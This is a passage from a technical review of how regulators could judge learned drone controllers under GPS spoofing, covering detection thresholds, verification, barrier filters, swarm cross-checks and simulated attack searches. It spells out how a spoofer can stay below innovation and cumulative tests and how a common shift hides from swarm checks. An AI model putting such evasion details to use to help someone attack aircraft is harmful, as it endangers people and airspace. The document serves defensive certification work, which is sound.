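Adding up the innovations and testing the sum detects a steady bias better. Errors in genuine readings partly cancel, so the sum of n of them has a standard deviation of only 2√n, while a steady bias of b per reading adds up to n × b. A five-sigma test on the sum raises an alarm when n × b exceeds 10√n, which happens after 100/b² readings. By then the estimate has moved 10/b metres.

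| Innovation held at | Drift | Time until the cumulative test raises an alarm | Movement of the estimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.8 m |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 5 s | 5 m |
| 0.33 m | 0.17 m/s | 3 minutes | 30 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 500 s | 50 m |

A spoofer can move the drone further without being detected by taking longer. In this example, the undetected movement cannot exceed √n metres after n readings, no matter how the spoofer varies the bias. The 30 m shift that caused the parcel drone's collision therefore takes at least three minutes, during which the drone flies 2.7 km of its route. Over the whole 20-minute flight, the limit is about 77 m.

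These figures assume that the sum starts when the attack does. If it starts at take-off, the genuine readings before the attack widen the allowance, and a spoofer who waits five minutes can move the estimate about 40 m in 13 seconds. Murguia and Ruths analyse a test called CUSUM that avoids this problem. At each reading it adds innovation²/S to a total and subtracts a fixed amount, but never lets the total fall below zero, so a long period without an attack does not widen the allowance. The fixed amount must exceed 1 for a single axis, or ordinary noise would eventually trigger an alarm. If it is 1.5, a spoofer who holds the innovation just under 2.45 m never raises the total above zero and can move the estimate 1.2 metres per second for the rest of the flight. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) studies a compromise that uses a fixed number of recent readings,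 and finds that tests that include past readings limit an undetected attacker more than single-reading tests do.

Real estimators differ from the example in ways that mostly help the spoofer. They correct their velocity as well as their position, so a constant bias makes the drift accelerate. Reflections from buildings produce errors that last for many readings, so a designer has to loosen a cumulative test to avoid constant false alarms. The derivation also assumes a rejected reading has no effect, but PX4's default mode can eventually reset the position to match the rejected readings. Panda derives error bounds for the more realistic case in which inertial readings arrive much more often than GNSS readings.

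### Bounding the policy's command

Once engineers have a limit on the position error, they can use neural-network verification to find what the policy might command for any error within that limit, without trying the inputs one by one.

A tiny network shows how. Its only input, x, is the measured gap in metres to traffic on the west side, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 30 − x)

h₂ = max(0, 20 − x)

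shift to the east = h₁ − h₂

This is the parcel drone's separation rule, with the shift limited to 10 m. Suppose the true gap is 20 m and the error is at most 2 m, so x lies between 18 and 22. Then h₁ lies between 8 and 12 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so the shift must lie between 6 and 12 m. This range is correct but too wide, because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = 22, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 18.

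Splitting the problem at x = 20 gives exact bounds. Below 20, both units are active and the shift is (30 − x) − (20 − x) = 10 m. Above 20, the second unit is off and the shift is 30 − x, which lies between 8 and 10 m. The network therefore commands a shift of between 8 and 10 m for every error up to 2 m. If the requirement were a shift of at least 7 m, the split would prove that the network meets it, while the crude calculation would be inconclusive.

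Practical verifiers do the same on a much larger scale. They carry linear bounds through every layer, which preserves some of the connection between units. When the bounds are too loose, they split the problem. They stop when they have proved every piece, found a counterexample, or run out of time. Each split can double the work, so the time needed depends on how many units could be on or off within the input range.

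Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools for verifying neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds many pieces of a problem at once on a graphics processor. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one.

The organisers also had to tighten their rules on rounding. In earlier years they had accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's processor rounds, so an applicant would need to prove the property with some margin and then show that the rounding error stays within it.

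The best-known proofs in aviation concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed the lookup tables of an early version into 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex solver to prove properties of individual networks, such as that one outputs an advisory for a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The networks are still a benchmark for verifiers.

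Each of those properties concerns a single piece of advice. In *Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran examined what happens when an aircraft follows the advice over time. They found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites their paper.

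The parcel drone's encounter shows the same problem with GPS errors. The 10 m shift that caused the collision is within the range covered by the tiny network's proof, so the proof must also include the true positions.

### From one command to a whole flight

Reachability analysis covers the complete control loop. It starts with a set of possible true states, bounds the commands the policy could give in any of them, computes every state those commands could lead to, and repeats from there. If none of the resulting sets includes a collision, no collision can happen in the period analysed.

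Suppose the true gap is between 19 and 21 m and the error is again at most 2 m. The tiny network receives between 17 and 23 m and commands between 7 and 10 m. Adding the ranges gives a new gap of 26 to 31 m. The real minimum is 28 m, because the network commands 7 m only when the gap starts at 21 m. An analysis that ignores this link between gap and command makes every set a little too large, and the excess builds up over many steps until the sets include collisions that could never happen. The analysis is then inconclusive, even if the drone is safe.

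When the tiny network receives a gap between 20 and 30 m, it commands the shift that would widen it to exactly 30 m. The true gap after the shift is therefore 30 m minus the error. A 2 m error leaves a gap of 28 m, and the 30 m error in the parcel drone's encounter left no gap at all.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the estimation error as adversarial, able to take any value up to a limit at every moment. It works backwards from failure to compute all the starting states from which some sequence of errors could cause it. The method suits GPS spoofing well because it doesn't assume that errors are random.

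Lin and colleagues first analyse an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers it. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. They proved that it stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors remain within limits that cover 99.68% of its errors on a set of simulated images. When they widened the limits to cover 99.7%, the proof failed and the worst-case errors drove the aircraft off the runway, although other settings of the steering formula remained safe. Covering 99.68% of errors may be good enough for ordinary camera errors, but an attacker would choose errors outside the limits.

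The second case is a rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 10 cm every second until it switches on its headlights. For a conventional controller, Lin and colleagues compared their analysis with 10,000 random simulations from each starting state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the analysis found, because a random sequence of errors rarely pushes in the worst direction for long enough. For the learned controller, they used α,β-CROWN to bound its commands, then calculated how long the rover could safely drive before it needed its lights. A designer could treat GPS drift in the same way, as an error that grows at a known maximum rate until the drone gets a position from another source.

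Bounding a network at every point on a grid is difficult for systems with many variables. Lin and colleagues divided time and each of the rover's three state variables into 100 steps, which gave 100 million points. Bounding the network at all of them took about 30 minutes. With 100 steps each, twelve variables would need 10²⁴ points.

Other methods avoid a complete grid. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests a tool that represents the aircraft's motion and the network as one chain of linear bounds, and splits whichever part loosens the bounds most. On 12 standard problems, the tool proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed the reachable states in the four problems whose specifications are false. It succeeded on a six-variable orientation-control problem in 3.5 seconds. A wheeled-vehicle problem took it 79 seconds, compared with more than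 four and a half hours for an older tool.

The problem closest to the parcel drone is a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 units. None of the tools that could be applied to it produced a conclusive result. The proofs also treat motion as discrete steps, whereas a real drone moves continuously. Akinwande and colleagues note that the closed loop behaves differently in discrete steps, so a tool that does well on continuous-motion problems may not do well on their discrete-step versions.

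Researchers often simplify the aircraft to make a proof feasible. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analyses a quadrotor under bounded state errors, using a model with six variables and linear equations of motion, and a network with two layers of 32 units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a camera-based aircraft-taxiing controller joined to a second network that generates the runway image from the aircraft's position. This reduces the input from thousands of pixels to four numbers, but any proof applies only to images the second network can generate.

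The parcel drone's policy, with two layers of 64 units, is small enough for current verifiers to bound its commands over a modest range of errors. The complete loop is harder to verify because it has twelve variables for the drone's own motion, six for the other aircraft's position and velocity, and six for the estimator's estimate of the drone's position and velocity. An applicant could remove about half of these variables by replacing the inner control loops in the model with a simple bound on how closely the drone follows a velocity command, but would then have to justify that bound by test.

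### Barrier functions

A designer can avoid analysing the network by filtering its output. A control barrier function supplies the rule for such a filter. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory and a version for imperfect measurements.

The designer chooses a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive or zero when the aircraft is safe. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. For the parcel drone, h could be the gap to traffic minus 10 m. The filter then enforces

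rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second and the gap is 30 m, h is 20 and the drone may close the gap at up to 10 metres per second. At 12 m it may close at only 1 metre per second, and at 10 m it may not close at all. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so a drone that starts in the safe set stays there.

The filter changes the policy's command only when the command breaks the rule, and makes the smallest change possible. Dean and colleagues' theorem applies to any controller that obeys the rule and varies smoothly enough. A manufacturer could retrain the policy every week without repeating the proof, which makes the approach attractive for certification.

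But h depends on the true state, and the filter has only an estimate. Dean and colleagues assume that the estimation error never exceeds a known bound, ε, and demand extra margin. In the parcel drone's case the rule becomes

rate of change of h ≥ −α × (estimated h − ε)

If ε is 2 m, the drone stops approaching when the estimated gap is 12 m, so the true gap is at least 10 m. The general version also accounts for the error's effect on the aircraft's predicted motion and requires more margin for large commands.

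If ε is 30 m, the method fails. Traffic that appears 20 m to the west could be anywhere from 50 m west to 10 m east, so no sideways command is safe for every possible position. Lin and colleagues point out that a suitable robust barrier function may not exist when the error bound is large. Designers often add a term that lets the software break the rule at a penalty, so that it can always return some command. This is sensible engineering, but the filter's guarantee no longer holds while the rule is broken, and an applicant should at least record when that happens.

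Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Dean and colleagues put no limit on the size of a command, although a real drone's acceleration is limited. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves safety with both limited commands and estimation error. It shows that the true state stays in the safe set if the estimate stays in a suitably reduced one. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) aims for a guarantee that weakens gradually, so that small errors leave it intact and larger ones expand the set of states that the aircraft might enter. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) adds learning to the barrier method itself, and *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares filters of this kind on a learned separation policy. The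 methods in all of these papers still need a bound on the error or some description of it.

### Drones that check one another

Neighbouring drones could help to provide that bound by using radio to measure the distances between them and comparing these with their GPS positions. If a spoofer moves one drone's GPS position by 30 m, the distances no longer match and the other drones can detect the error.

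Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, consider a spoofer who moves them all together. If z₁ and z₂ are two reported positions and c is the common shift, then

(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂

The shift cancels in the relative position of every pair of drones, and the measured distances do not change. Any detector that uses only relative positions and distances therefore receives the same data with and without the attack, so better thresholds or more drones would not help. RAIM cannot detect a consistent set of false satellite distances for much the same reason.

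Park and Yoo confirmed this in simulation. A method that compares GPS positions with measured distances scored between 0.48 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more elaborate cooperative method flagged one attack in 60, a lower rate than its 5% false alarm rate. A single transmitter can shift the positions of up to nine receivers by exactly the same amount, and larger groups would need several coordinated transmitters.

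The common shift endangers everything outside the group, including buildings, people on the ground and a helicopter receiving genuine GPS signals, even though it does not bring the drones closer to one another.

One trusted position that does not come from satellites makes the shift visible. Detecting a rotation of the whole group takes two, and recovering every drone's true position takes three that are not in a straight line. These references have errors of their own. If one drifts at up to γ centimetres per second, and the attack starts at time t out of a total T, Park and Yoo show that their detector can find only attacks faster than

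2γ / (1 − t/T)

For a drift of 1 cm per second and an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the run, this is 2.7 cm per second. Measurement noise added another 1.3 cm per second in the simulations. A spoofer that stayed just below the combined rate of 4 cm per second could move the group about 2.4 m during the remaining 60 seconds of an 80-second run.

Their proof covers only the comparison between drones. A monitor that examined the sequence of each drone's own innovations detected the attack in all 20 runs at every speed tested, from 2 to 20 cm per second, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. ArduPilot's built-in checks never raised an alarm. Detecting false GPS does not give a drone its true position. With trusted references on four of eight drones, Park and Yoo recovered the positions of the other four to within 0.39 m after GPS had drifted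 by 10 m.

### Attacks on the error bound

Verification, reachability analysis and barrier functions all start from a bound on the estimation error, which engineers usually derive from ordinary sensor noise. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the error can become during an undetected attack. Their example is a stable system with two state variables and a detector set never to raise a false alarm. The largest possible error is 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack. When a safety filter used the normal bound, a simulated attack drove the system out of its safe set, but the same filter kept the system safe when it used the larger bound.

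Stafström and colleagues also prove that with a detector set to raise no false alarms, the bound under attack can never be smaller than the normal bound. The two are equal only under a condition that rarely holds. A designer can accept some false alarms, reduce the weight that the estimator gives to the sensor, or use the larger bound and have the aircraft fly more cautiously. In trials on random systems, the estimator that Stafström and colleagues designed often allowed a 25% lower detector limit without many more false alarms.

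A finite bound under attack exists only if the system returns to rest by itself. A drone's horizontal position does not, because only the controller pulls the drone back to its route, and the controller uses the estimated position. An undetected spoofer can therefore move the drone any distance, given enough time. A manufacturer's proof that the parcel drone is safe for GPS errors up to 3 m may be valid, but it does not apply to a spoofed flight.

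In a flight of limited length, an undetected spoofer can move the drone's position estimate only a limited distance. In the idealised example with the cumulative test, that limit was about 77 m over 20 minutes, which is too large to be useful when the drone keeps only 30 m from traffic. If the drone instead corrected its position every 20 seconds from a camera or ground beacon, and restarted the test each time, the spoofer could move the estimate no more than 10 m between corrections. The drone would then keep 20 m from traffic, less the error of the correction, which the manufacturer can measure in flight.

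## Evidence from simulated spoofing of learned controllers

A simulator can run a realistic drone, its estimator and its policy together for as long as the tester likes, while no current tool can prove much about that combination over a whole flight. But each run covers only one sequence of position errors, so the value of the evidence depends on which errors the tester tries.

### Random errors and searched errors

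A test that adds random noise to the GPS position and counts collisions can miss the errors a spoofer would choose. Suppose a collision requires the error to point east for 50 consecutive readings, or ten seconds at five readings a second. If each random error is equally likely to point east or west, this happens about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, but a spoofer can make it happen every time.

Adversarial search uses an optimiser to choose the errors. It simulates a flight, scores how badly the flight went, adjusts the errors and tries again. This method has already been used to test ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their optimiser chose the pilots' manoeuvres step by step.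 It earned reward for bringing the aircraft closer together and for choosing manoeuvres that were likely according to radar records.

The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting situations, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received the same climb instruction and closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X.

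*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such searches, or stress tests, as one of several kinds of evidence. They look for ways a system can fail, while random simulation estimates how often it will fail, using a statistical model of air traffic that researchers built from nine months of American radar tracks. Neither method covers every case, so neither gives a guarantee. Developers of the airliner version also flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check and correct the simulators.

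Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. They found them from 10 of 2,700 starting situations, compared with 22 for encounters in which only the old system failed. A drone manufacturer could run the same comparison after retraining a policy to look for encounters that the old network handled safely and the new one does not.

### A search for harmful GPS errors

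Panda applied adversarial search to a learned policy that received false GNSS positions. The policy takes twelve inputs and outputs a velocity command to fly a simulated quadrotor to a goal among other moving aircraft.

A short formula generates the false signal from information about the flight. It returns an offset, up to a fixed limit, which the simulator adds to the GNSS position. The optimiser changes the formula's parameters but not the policy. For each setting, Panda simulated repeated flights and measured how much reward the policy lost and what share of GNSS readings failed the innovation test.

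An attack that does more harm is often easier to detect, so there is no single worst attack. Panda kept each setting that no other setting beat on both harm and difficulty of detection (the Pareto-optimal set). He compared three search methods and chose Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings. The search concentrated on attacks that failed the innovation test on about 5% of readings, which Panda treats as the nominal level.

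A setting can look harmful just because its few test flights happened to go badly. Panda therefore retested the best candidates on a larger number of new flights and kept those that still qualified. An applicant who skipped this step would probably overstate the harm.

### Policy sensitivity

Panda also proved a result about how a small false offset leads to harm. Its starting point is a chain of three sensitivities:

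change in command ≈ J × G × K × false offset

K is the share of the innovation that the estimator adds to its estimate. G is how much the policy's inputs change when the estimate changes, and J is how much the command changes when those inputs change. In three dimensions, K, G and J are matrices.

Suppose the parcel drone has traffic 25 m to the west and its separation rule requires a 5 m shift east. If K is 0.2, a reading that is 1 m too far east moves the estimate 20 cm east. The traffic then appears to be 25.2 m away, and the drone shifts only 4.8 m. Each metre of false offset in a single reading therefore shortens the manoeuvre by 20 cm.

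The theorem covers any policy for which such a change in the command affects the expected reward. For very small offsets, the effect is proportional to the offset, so if an offset in one direction raises the reward, the opposite offset lowers it. The spoofer can shrink the harmful offset until it passes the innovation test. An innovation test therefore cannot rule out all harm, whatever its limit, as long as genuine readings pass by some margin.

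But the theorem does not give the size of the harm, and 20 cm is trivial. Its condition also becomes harder to meet as the policy improves. If a policy always gave the best possible command, a tiny change in that command would barely reduce its reward. Panda tested the approximation with offsets of between 5 mm and 40 cm in the estimate. The approximation predicted the change in the command well for the smallest offsets and less well for larger ones.

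The chain also leaves out part of the danger. In the parcel drone's collision, the command was the same as it would have been without spoofing, and the harm came from the difference between the drone's true position and its spoofed one. Only a simulation of the whole loop includes both this position error and spoofing's effect on commands.

### What the searched errors did

Panda compared two searched attacks with three simpler ones:

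| False signal | Missions that succeeded | How well detectors told its innovations from honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | Not applicable |
| Constant offset | 45% | Poorly |
| Regular oscillation, chosen for impact | 59% | Almost perfectly |
| Oscillation that opposes progress to the goal | 67% | Almost perfectly |
| Two searched attacks | 28–29% | Little or no better than chance |

The median collision rate rose from 2% in flights without spoofing to 70–72% under the attacks found by search. Nearly every failed mission therefore seems to have ended in a collision, rather than with the drone lost or late.

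The constant offset should be more prominent in the paper's abstract, because it lowered mission success by 53 percentage points, about three quarters of the drop caused by the attacks found through search. A certifier who tested only a few constant offsets would have learned that this policy was unsafe under spoofing.

Panda measured detection with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each short window of innovations a suspicion score. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen window from an attacked flight scores higher than one from an unattacked flight. If three unattacked windows score 1, 3 and 5 and three attacked ones score 2, 4 and 6, the attacked window scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

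On the attacks found by search, the four detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56. The search targeted only the innovation test, but the other three detectors, including a cumulative test and a neural network, did no better. This suggests that adding a second detector that uses the same innovations would provide little extra protection.

Panda also tested detectors that examine the estimated flight path. Two recurrent neural networks, used to recognise departures from normal flight, raised an alarm in 10–15% of flights under the searched attacks. They did so in about 100% of flights under the oscillation chosen for impact, but only 30–40% under the constant offset. The large drop from 100% to 10–15% therefore depends on comparing the searched attacks with one that is very easy to detect. A certifier would also need to know the false alarm rate in flights without spoofing, because if that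 were also 10%, an alarm would be almost no evidence of an attack.

The gap between predicted and actual reward looked like a more promising signal. During training, a second network learns to predict the reward that the policy will earn. Under the searched attacks, the reward averaged over a whole flight tended to fall short of these predictions. A tester could use this signal in a simulator, but a drone may not be able to use it in flight because calculating the reward requires the true distance to the nearest obstacle.

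Park and Yoo's innovation monitor caught every attack, which seems to contradict Panda, but the two studies tested different attacks. Park and Yoo used a steady drift, while Panda used an offset that changed with the flight and came from a search that penalised detection. Park and Yoo also found that their separate position-reference detector took 5.7 times as long to detect a drift when most of the movement came at the end. A detection rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and an applicant should search for attacks against the particular detector on the aircraft.

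### A drone that could see the obstacle

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, by Jung, Hong and Yoon, tested a policy that uses a camera, which Panda's drone lacks. The policy receives the distance and direction to its destination and a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is ahead. Every tenth of a second it returns a speed and a turn. The false GPS changes only the apparent distance and direction to the destination, so the depth image remains accurate.

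Jung and colleagues first assumed an attacker who knows the policy's parameters, can estimate what the camera sees, and can feed the drone any false position. The attacker tries positions on a copy of the policy until one produces a command to fly towards an obstacle. The simulated drone crashed, but few real attackers would have this knowledge, and the false positions did not have to pass any consistency check.

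The paper's second attacker has to stay within what PX4 accepts. In a separate simulation with the PX4 software, spoofing moved the position estimate steadily without failing the software's innovation test. The paper gives two sizes for each step that differ by a factor of ten, but the total drift it reports, about 0.00035 degrees of latitude (39 m) in 35 seconds, shows which is correct. The drift rate was roughly 1 metre per second, the same as for the idealised estimator with an innovation of 2 m.

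They then applied a drift of this size to the policy's inputs in AirSim, a simulator with realistic images. An obstacle stood 100 m ahead and the destination was 150 m ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 m to one side. In both layouts, the drone reached its destination without spoofing but hit the obstacle when its GPS was spoofed. With only a handful of flights, these tests show that the failure is possible but not how often it would occur.

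This happened even though the camera showed the obstacle correctly throughout. Jung and colleagues' explanation is that one network handles both progress and avoidance, so a strong enough pull towards the false destination can outweigh the image. This is plausible, but they did not test it by separating the two tasks. A manufacturer that claims a camera protects the aircraft from spoofing therefore needs evidence that the policy, or a separate monitor, gives the camera priority when an obstacle is close.

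### Spoofing one drone so that another crashes

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, searched for attacks in which spoofing one drone's GPS makes another drone crash. Each drone in a swarm broadcasts its position and steers by its neighbours' positions as well as its own. If a spoofed drone broadcasts a false position, a neighbour with accurate GPS may move to restore the formation and hit something.

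Yao and colleagues tested two controllers, both of which follow hand-written rules. The Vicsek algorithm mainly keeps a formation together on the way to a destination, and the Olfati-Saber algorithm explores an area with many obstacles. The researchers gave one drone a constant sideways offset of 5 m or 10 m, in swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones. For each of the six combinations of offset and swarm size, they simulated 100 missions, all of which were collision-free without spoofing.

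The first search tool ranked pairs of drones by how strongly one influenced the other, then adjusted the timing of the false signal to bring the second drone closer to an obstacle. With the Vicsek algorithm, it found failures in 48.8% of missions on average, ranging from 21% for five drones and a 5 m offset to 74% for fifteen drones and a 10 m offset. With five drones and a 10 m offset, it found failures in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for a random search.

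The same tool found no failures with the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but Yao and colleagues' second tool found failures in 86.5% of missions with this algorithm and in 60.2% with Vicsek. A designer who used only the first tool could have mistaken its result for evidence of safety because, as Yao and colleagues say, it reports a mission as resilient when its search fails. The second tool looked for cases in which a drone passed an obstacle on one side without spoofing and on the other side with prolonged spoofing, because some duration in between would then probably cause a collision.

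This reversal warns certifiers that a search may find no failures only because it was a poor search. Finding a failure does disprove a claim of safety, at least in the simulator. An applicant who reports no failures should say how long the search ran and which methods it used, and should show that the search can find faults deliberately put into the controller.

Yao and colleagues also show that hand-written controllers can be fragile under spoofing. None of these three papers tests a learned controller and a conventional one against the same false signals, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from learning. Panda could have made this comparison with little extra work, since his network began by imitating a suitable conventional policy, and the results would have been very informative.

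### What an attacker would have to know and transmit

The papers assume quite different attackers:

| | Panda's searched attacks | Jung and colleagues' second attacker | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Learned | Learned | Hand-written |
| What the attacker knows | How the policy behaves in simulation, and live information about the flight | Positions of the drone, the obstacle and the destination | The control algorithm, the route and the obstacle's position |
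| Where the false value enters | GNSS position, before the estimator | The policy's position inputs, within a drift that PX4 accepted | GPS reading of one drone |
| Camera or other independent reference | None | Accurate depth camera | None |
| False radio signals | None | None | None |

Panda's optimiser does not need access to the network's internals, but it has to fly the policy many times. An outsider would need a copy of the policy or a close imitation to do this. The manufacturer already has the original, which is a good reason for it to do the search. The test may assume more knowledge than a typical attacker has, just as a structural test may use a heavier load than the aircraft should ever carry.

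The searched offset would also be difficult to produce by radio. It changes with the state of the flight, so a spoofer would have to follow the drone closely and adjust the signals between one GNSS reading and the next. A constant offset requires much less tracking and adjustment. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* models it as a fixed error in the distances the receiver measures. The constant offset did about three quarters of the damage in Panda's simulations, so spoofing remains a problem even if the more elaborate attacks are impractical.

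Jung and colleagues write that their second attacker needs only the drone's position, which would have to come from radar or from watching it. But the direction of the drift also depends on the obstacle and the destination. Yao and colleagues assume a spoofer can deceive one drone without affecting neighbours a few metres away. That requires precise control of signal strength, and in practice a ground transmitter might well deceive several drones at once.

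Real defences might also detect the larger swarm offsets. Yao and colleagues argue that most defences ignore errors below 10 m because ordinary GPS can be that far out. But they alter the GPS reading in software, and the offset appears all at once. The idealised estimator with a 6 m limit would accept a 5 m step and reject a 10 m one. A real spoofer might have to build up the larger offset gradually, but some of the collisions they found depend on spoofing that lasts only about a second.

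### Why a collision rate in a search is not an accident rate

A collision rate of 70% under spoofing does not mean that 70% of deliveries will end in a collision. The accident rate is a product:

collisions per flight = chance of an attack × chance that the receiver accepts it × chance that the flight then ends in a collision

Panda's figure is an estimate of the last factor, for the worst false signals he found and the traffic he simulated. If the receiver accepts half of all attempts, attacks on one flight in 100,000 would give an expected rate of 3.5 collisions per million flights, while an attacker outside the depot who targets every flight would raise it to 35 collisions per 100 flights. The simulation is the same in both cases, so the regulator cannot use it to decide which case to plan for.

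The swarm percentages are instead the share of missions in which the tool, after trying many false signals, found at least one that was harmful. They also include missions in which a drone got stuck without colliding. Comparing Yao and colleagues' 86.5% with Panda's 70–72% therefore does not show which controller is more dangerous.

In tests of ACAS X, the share of searches that found a failure was far higher than the failure rate in random simulations. Lee and colleagues found near collisions from 18% of their starting situations. In random simulations with the same traffic model, a later version of the software had a near collision in about 1.7 encounters per 10,000, roughly a thousandth of that share. Engineers could set aside many of the ACAS X failures because pilots almost never fly in the way that caused them, but they can't dismiss a spoofing failure as rare.

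### From the simulator to a real drone

Panda's policy is a research prototype. If the parcel drone had a 2% chance of collision on every 20-minute flight, it would have 6 collisions per 100 flight hours, 600 times the loss-of-control rate that SAIL IV allows. The comparison is harsh because Panda's airspace is deliberately busy, but no manufacturer would submit a policy with that record. A better policy might be less affected by false GPS positions, or it might follow them more accurately.

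His simulation also leaves out the receiver and adds the false offset directly to the GNSS position, so the results exclude the difficulty of capturing a receiver and any warning from a sudden change in signal strength. The estimator is simpler than a real one because it tracks only position and velocity, and corrects them with GNSS positions. According to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), ArduPilot's estimator also uses a magnetometer and a barometer. Neither measures horizontal position, so they would do little against a sideways shift. A GNSS receiver's velocity reading could matter more, because a spoofer would have to keep it consistent with the false position.

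The flight model and estimator come from *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (Panda and Guo, 2026), an earlier simulation study of reflections and delays in cities by the same researcher and a co-author. An undetected mistake in that code could affect both papers. Panda has published the training settings and code, which makes the work easier to repeat. He lists other policies and physical drones as future research.

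Jung and colleagues used more realistic software, but they ran PX4 in one simulator and the learned policy in another, linked only by the measured drift rate. When a real drone swerves, its accelerometers register the swerve and its estimator responds, which might expose the spoofing or help to hide it. Yao and colleagues' simulator supplied 100 GPS readings a second, far more than most receivers do, and had no wind.

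Park and Yoo came closer to a real system by running ArduPilot's own estimator and controller in the simulated loop, and in some tests they added a rendered camera view. The camera tests exposed a problem with the independent reference. The camera tracked position to about 6 cm within a working area roughly 4 m across, but its estimate diverged outside that area. A simpler simulation that gave the drone a perfect reference would not have revealed this problem.

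For the parcel drone, the manufacturer could run the actual autopilot software and the frozen policy together in a simulator, fed by a model of the GPS receiver. Engineers would first compare simulated flights without spoofing to recorded flights, as the ACAS X developers did, and then search for false positions that cause harm. If the search found a collision, they could replay the same sequence on the drone's own computer. If the failure recurred, a simplified estimator would be an unlikely cause.

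## Evidence from simulated trials of defences

A manufacturer whose search finds a harmful false position can retrain the policy, add a detector, or put a filter around the network. Researchers have tried all three in simulation. Some of the improvements are large, but most of the tests used false signals unlike those a patient spoofer would send.

### Training against a false picture of the traffic

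In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to keep delivery drones apart when their GPS is corrupted. The simulated drones, modelled on Amazon's MK30, fly along fixed routes of about 10 km that cross and merge. Once a second, the policy speeds its drone up by 2.57 metres per second, slows it down by the same amount or holds its speed. Its inputs are the drone's own state and the states broadcast by up to five neighbours, which all come from GPS and so can all be false at once.

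Training is a zero-sum game in which the adversary gains whatever the policy loses. Each second, with probability R, the adversary replaces the true traffic picture with a false one. It can change each position by up to 60 metres along each axis, each speed by 2 metres per second and each heading by 5 degrees. The policy acts on the false picture, but its reward depends on where the drones really are.

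Searching for the worst false picture at every step would make training very slow, so Zongo and colleagues derived a formula. It uses the critic, a second network that forecasts the policy's future reward:

false value = true value − κ × sign(slope of the forecast)

Here κ is the largest permitted change to a value, and the slope shows whether the forecast rises or falls as that value increases. If the forecast improves as a neighbour moves away, the formula brings the neighbour 60 m closer. Where the forecast is smooth, the formula's error is at most proportional to κ². Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their critic has kinks, where this error bound fails. A change of 60 m is large in a study that counts any pass under 100 m as a near mid-air collision.

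The formula searches for the picture with the worst forecast, which may not be the most harmful one. Making traffic appear closer than it is may only cause a drone to brake needlessly, so a spoofer who wanted a collision would more likely make it appear farther away.

Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy on accurate data. They then trained a copy with R as high as 0.5 and added two penalties. The first discourages the copy from giving different commands for the true and false pictures, and the second from departing from the ordinary policy when the data are accurate. Both were necessary, because a policy trained with only the first had many near collisions even with accurate GPS, and one trained with only the second deteriorated sharply once R exceeded about 0.5.

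They also proved a limit on the damage:

expected loss of reward ≤ γR / (1 − γ) × Q × √(2B)

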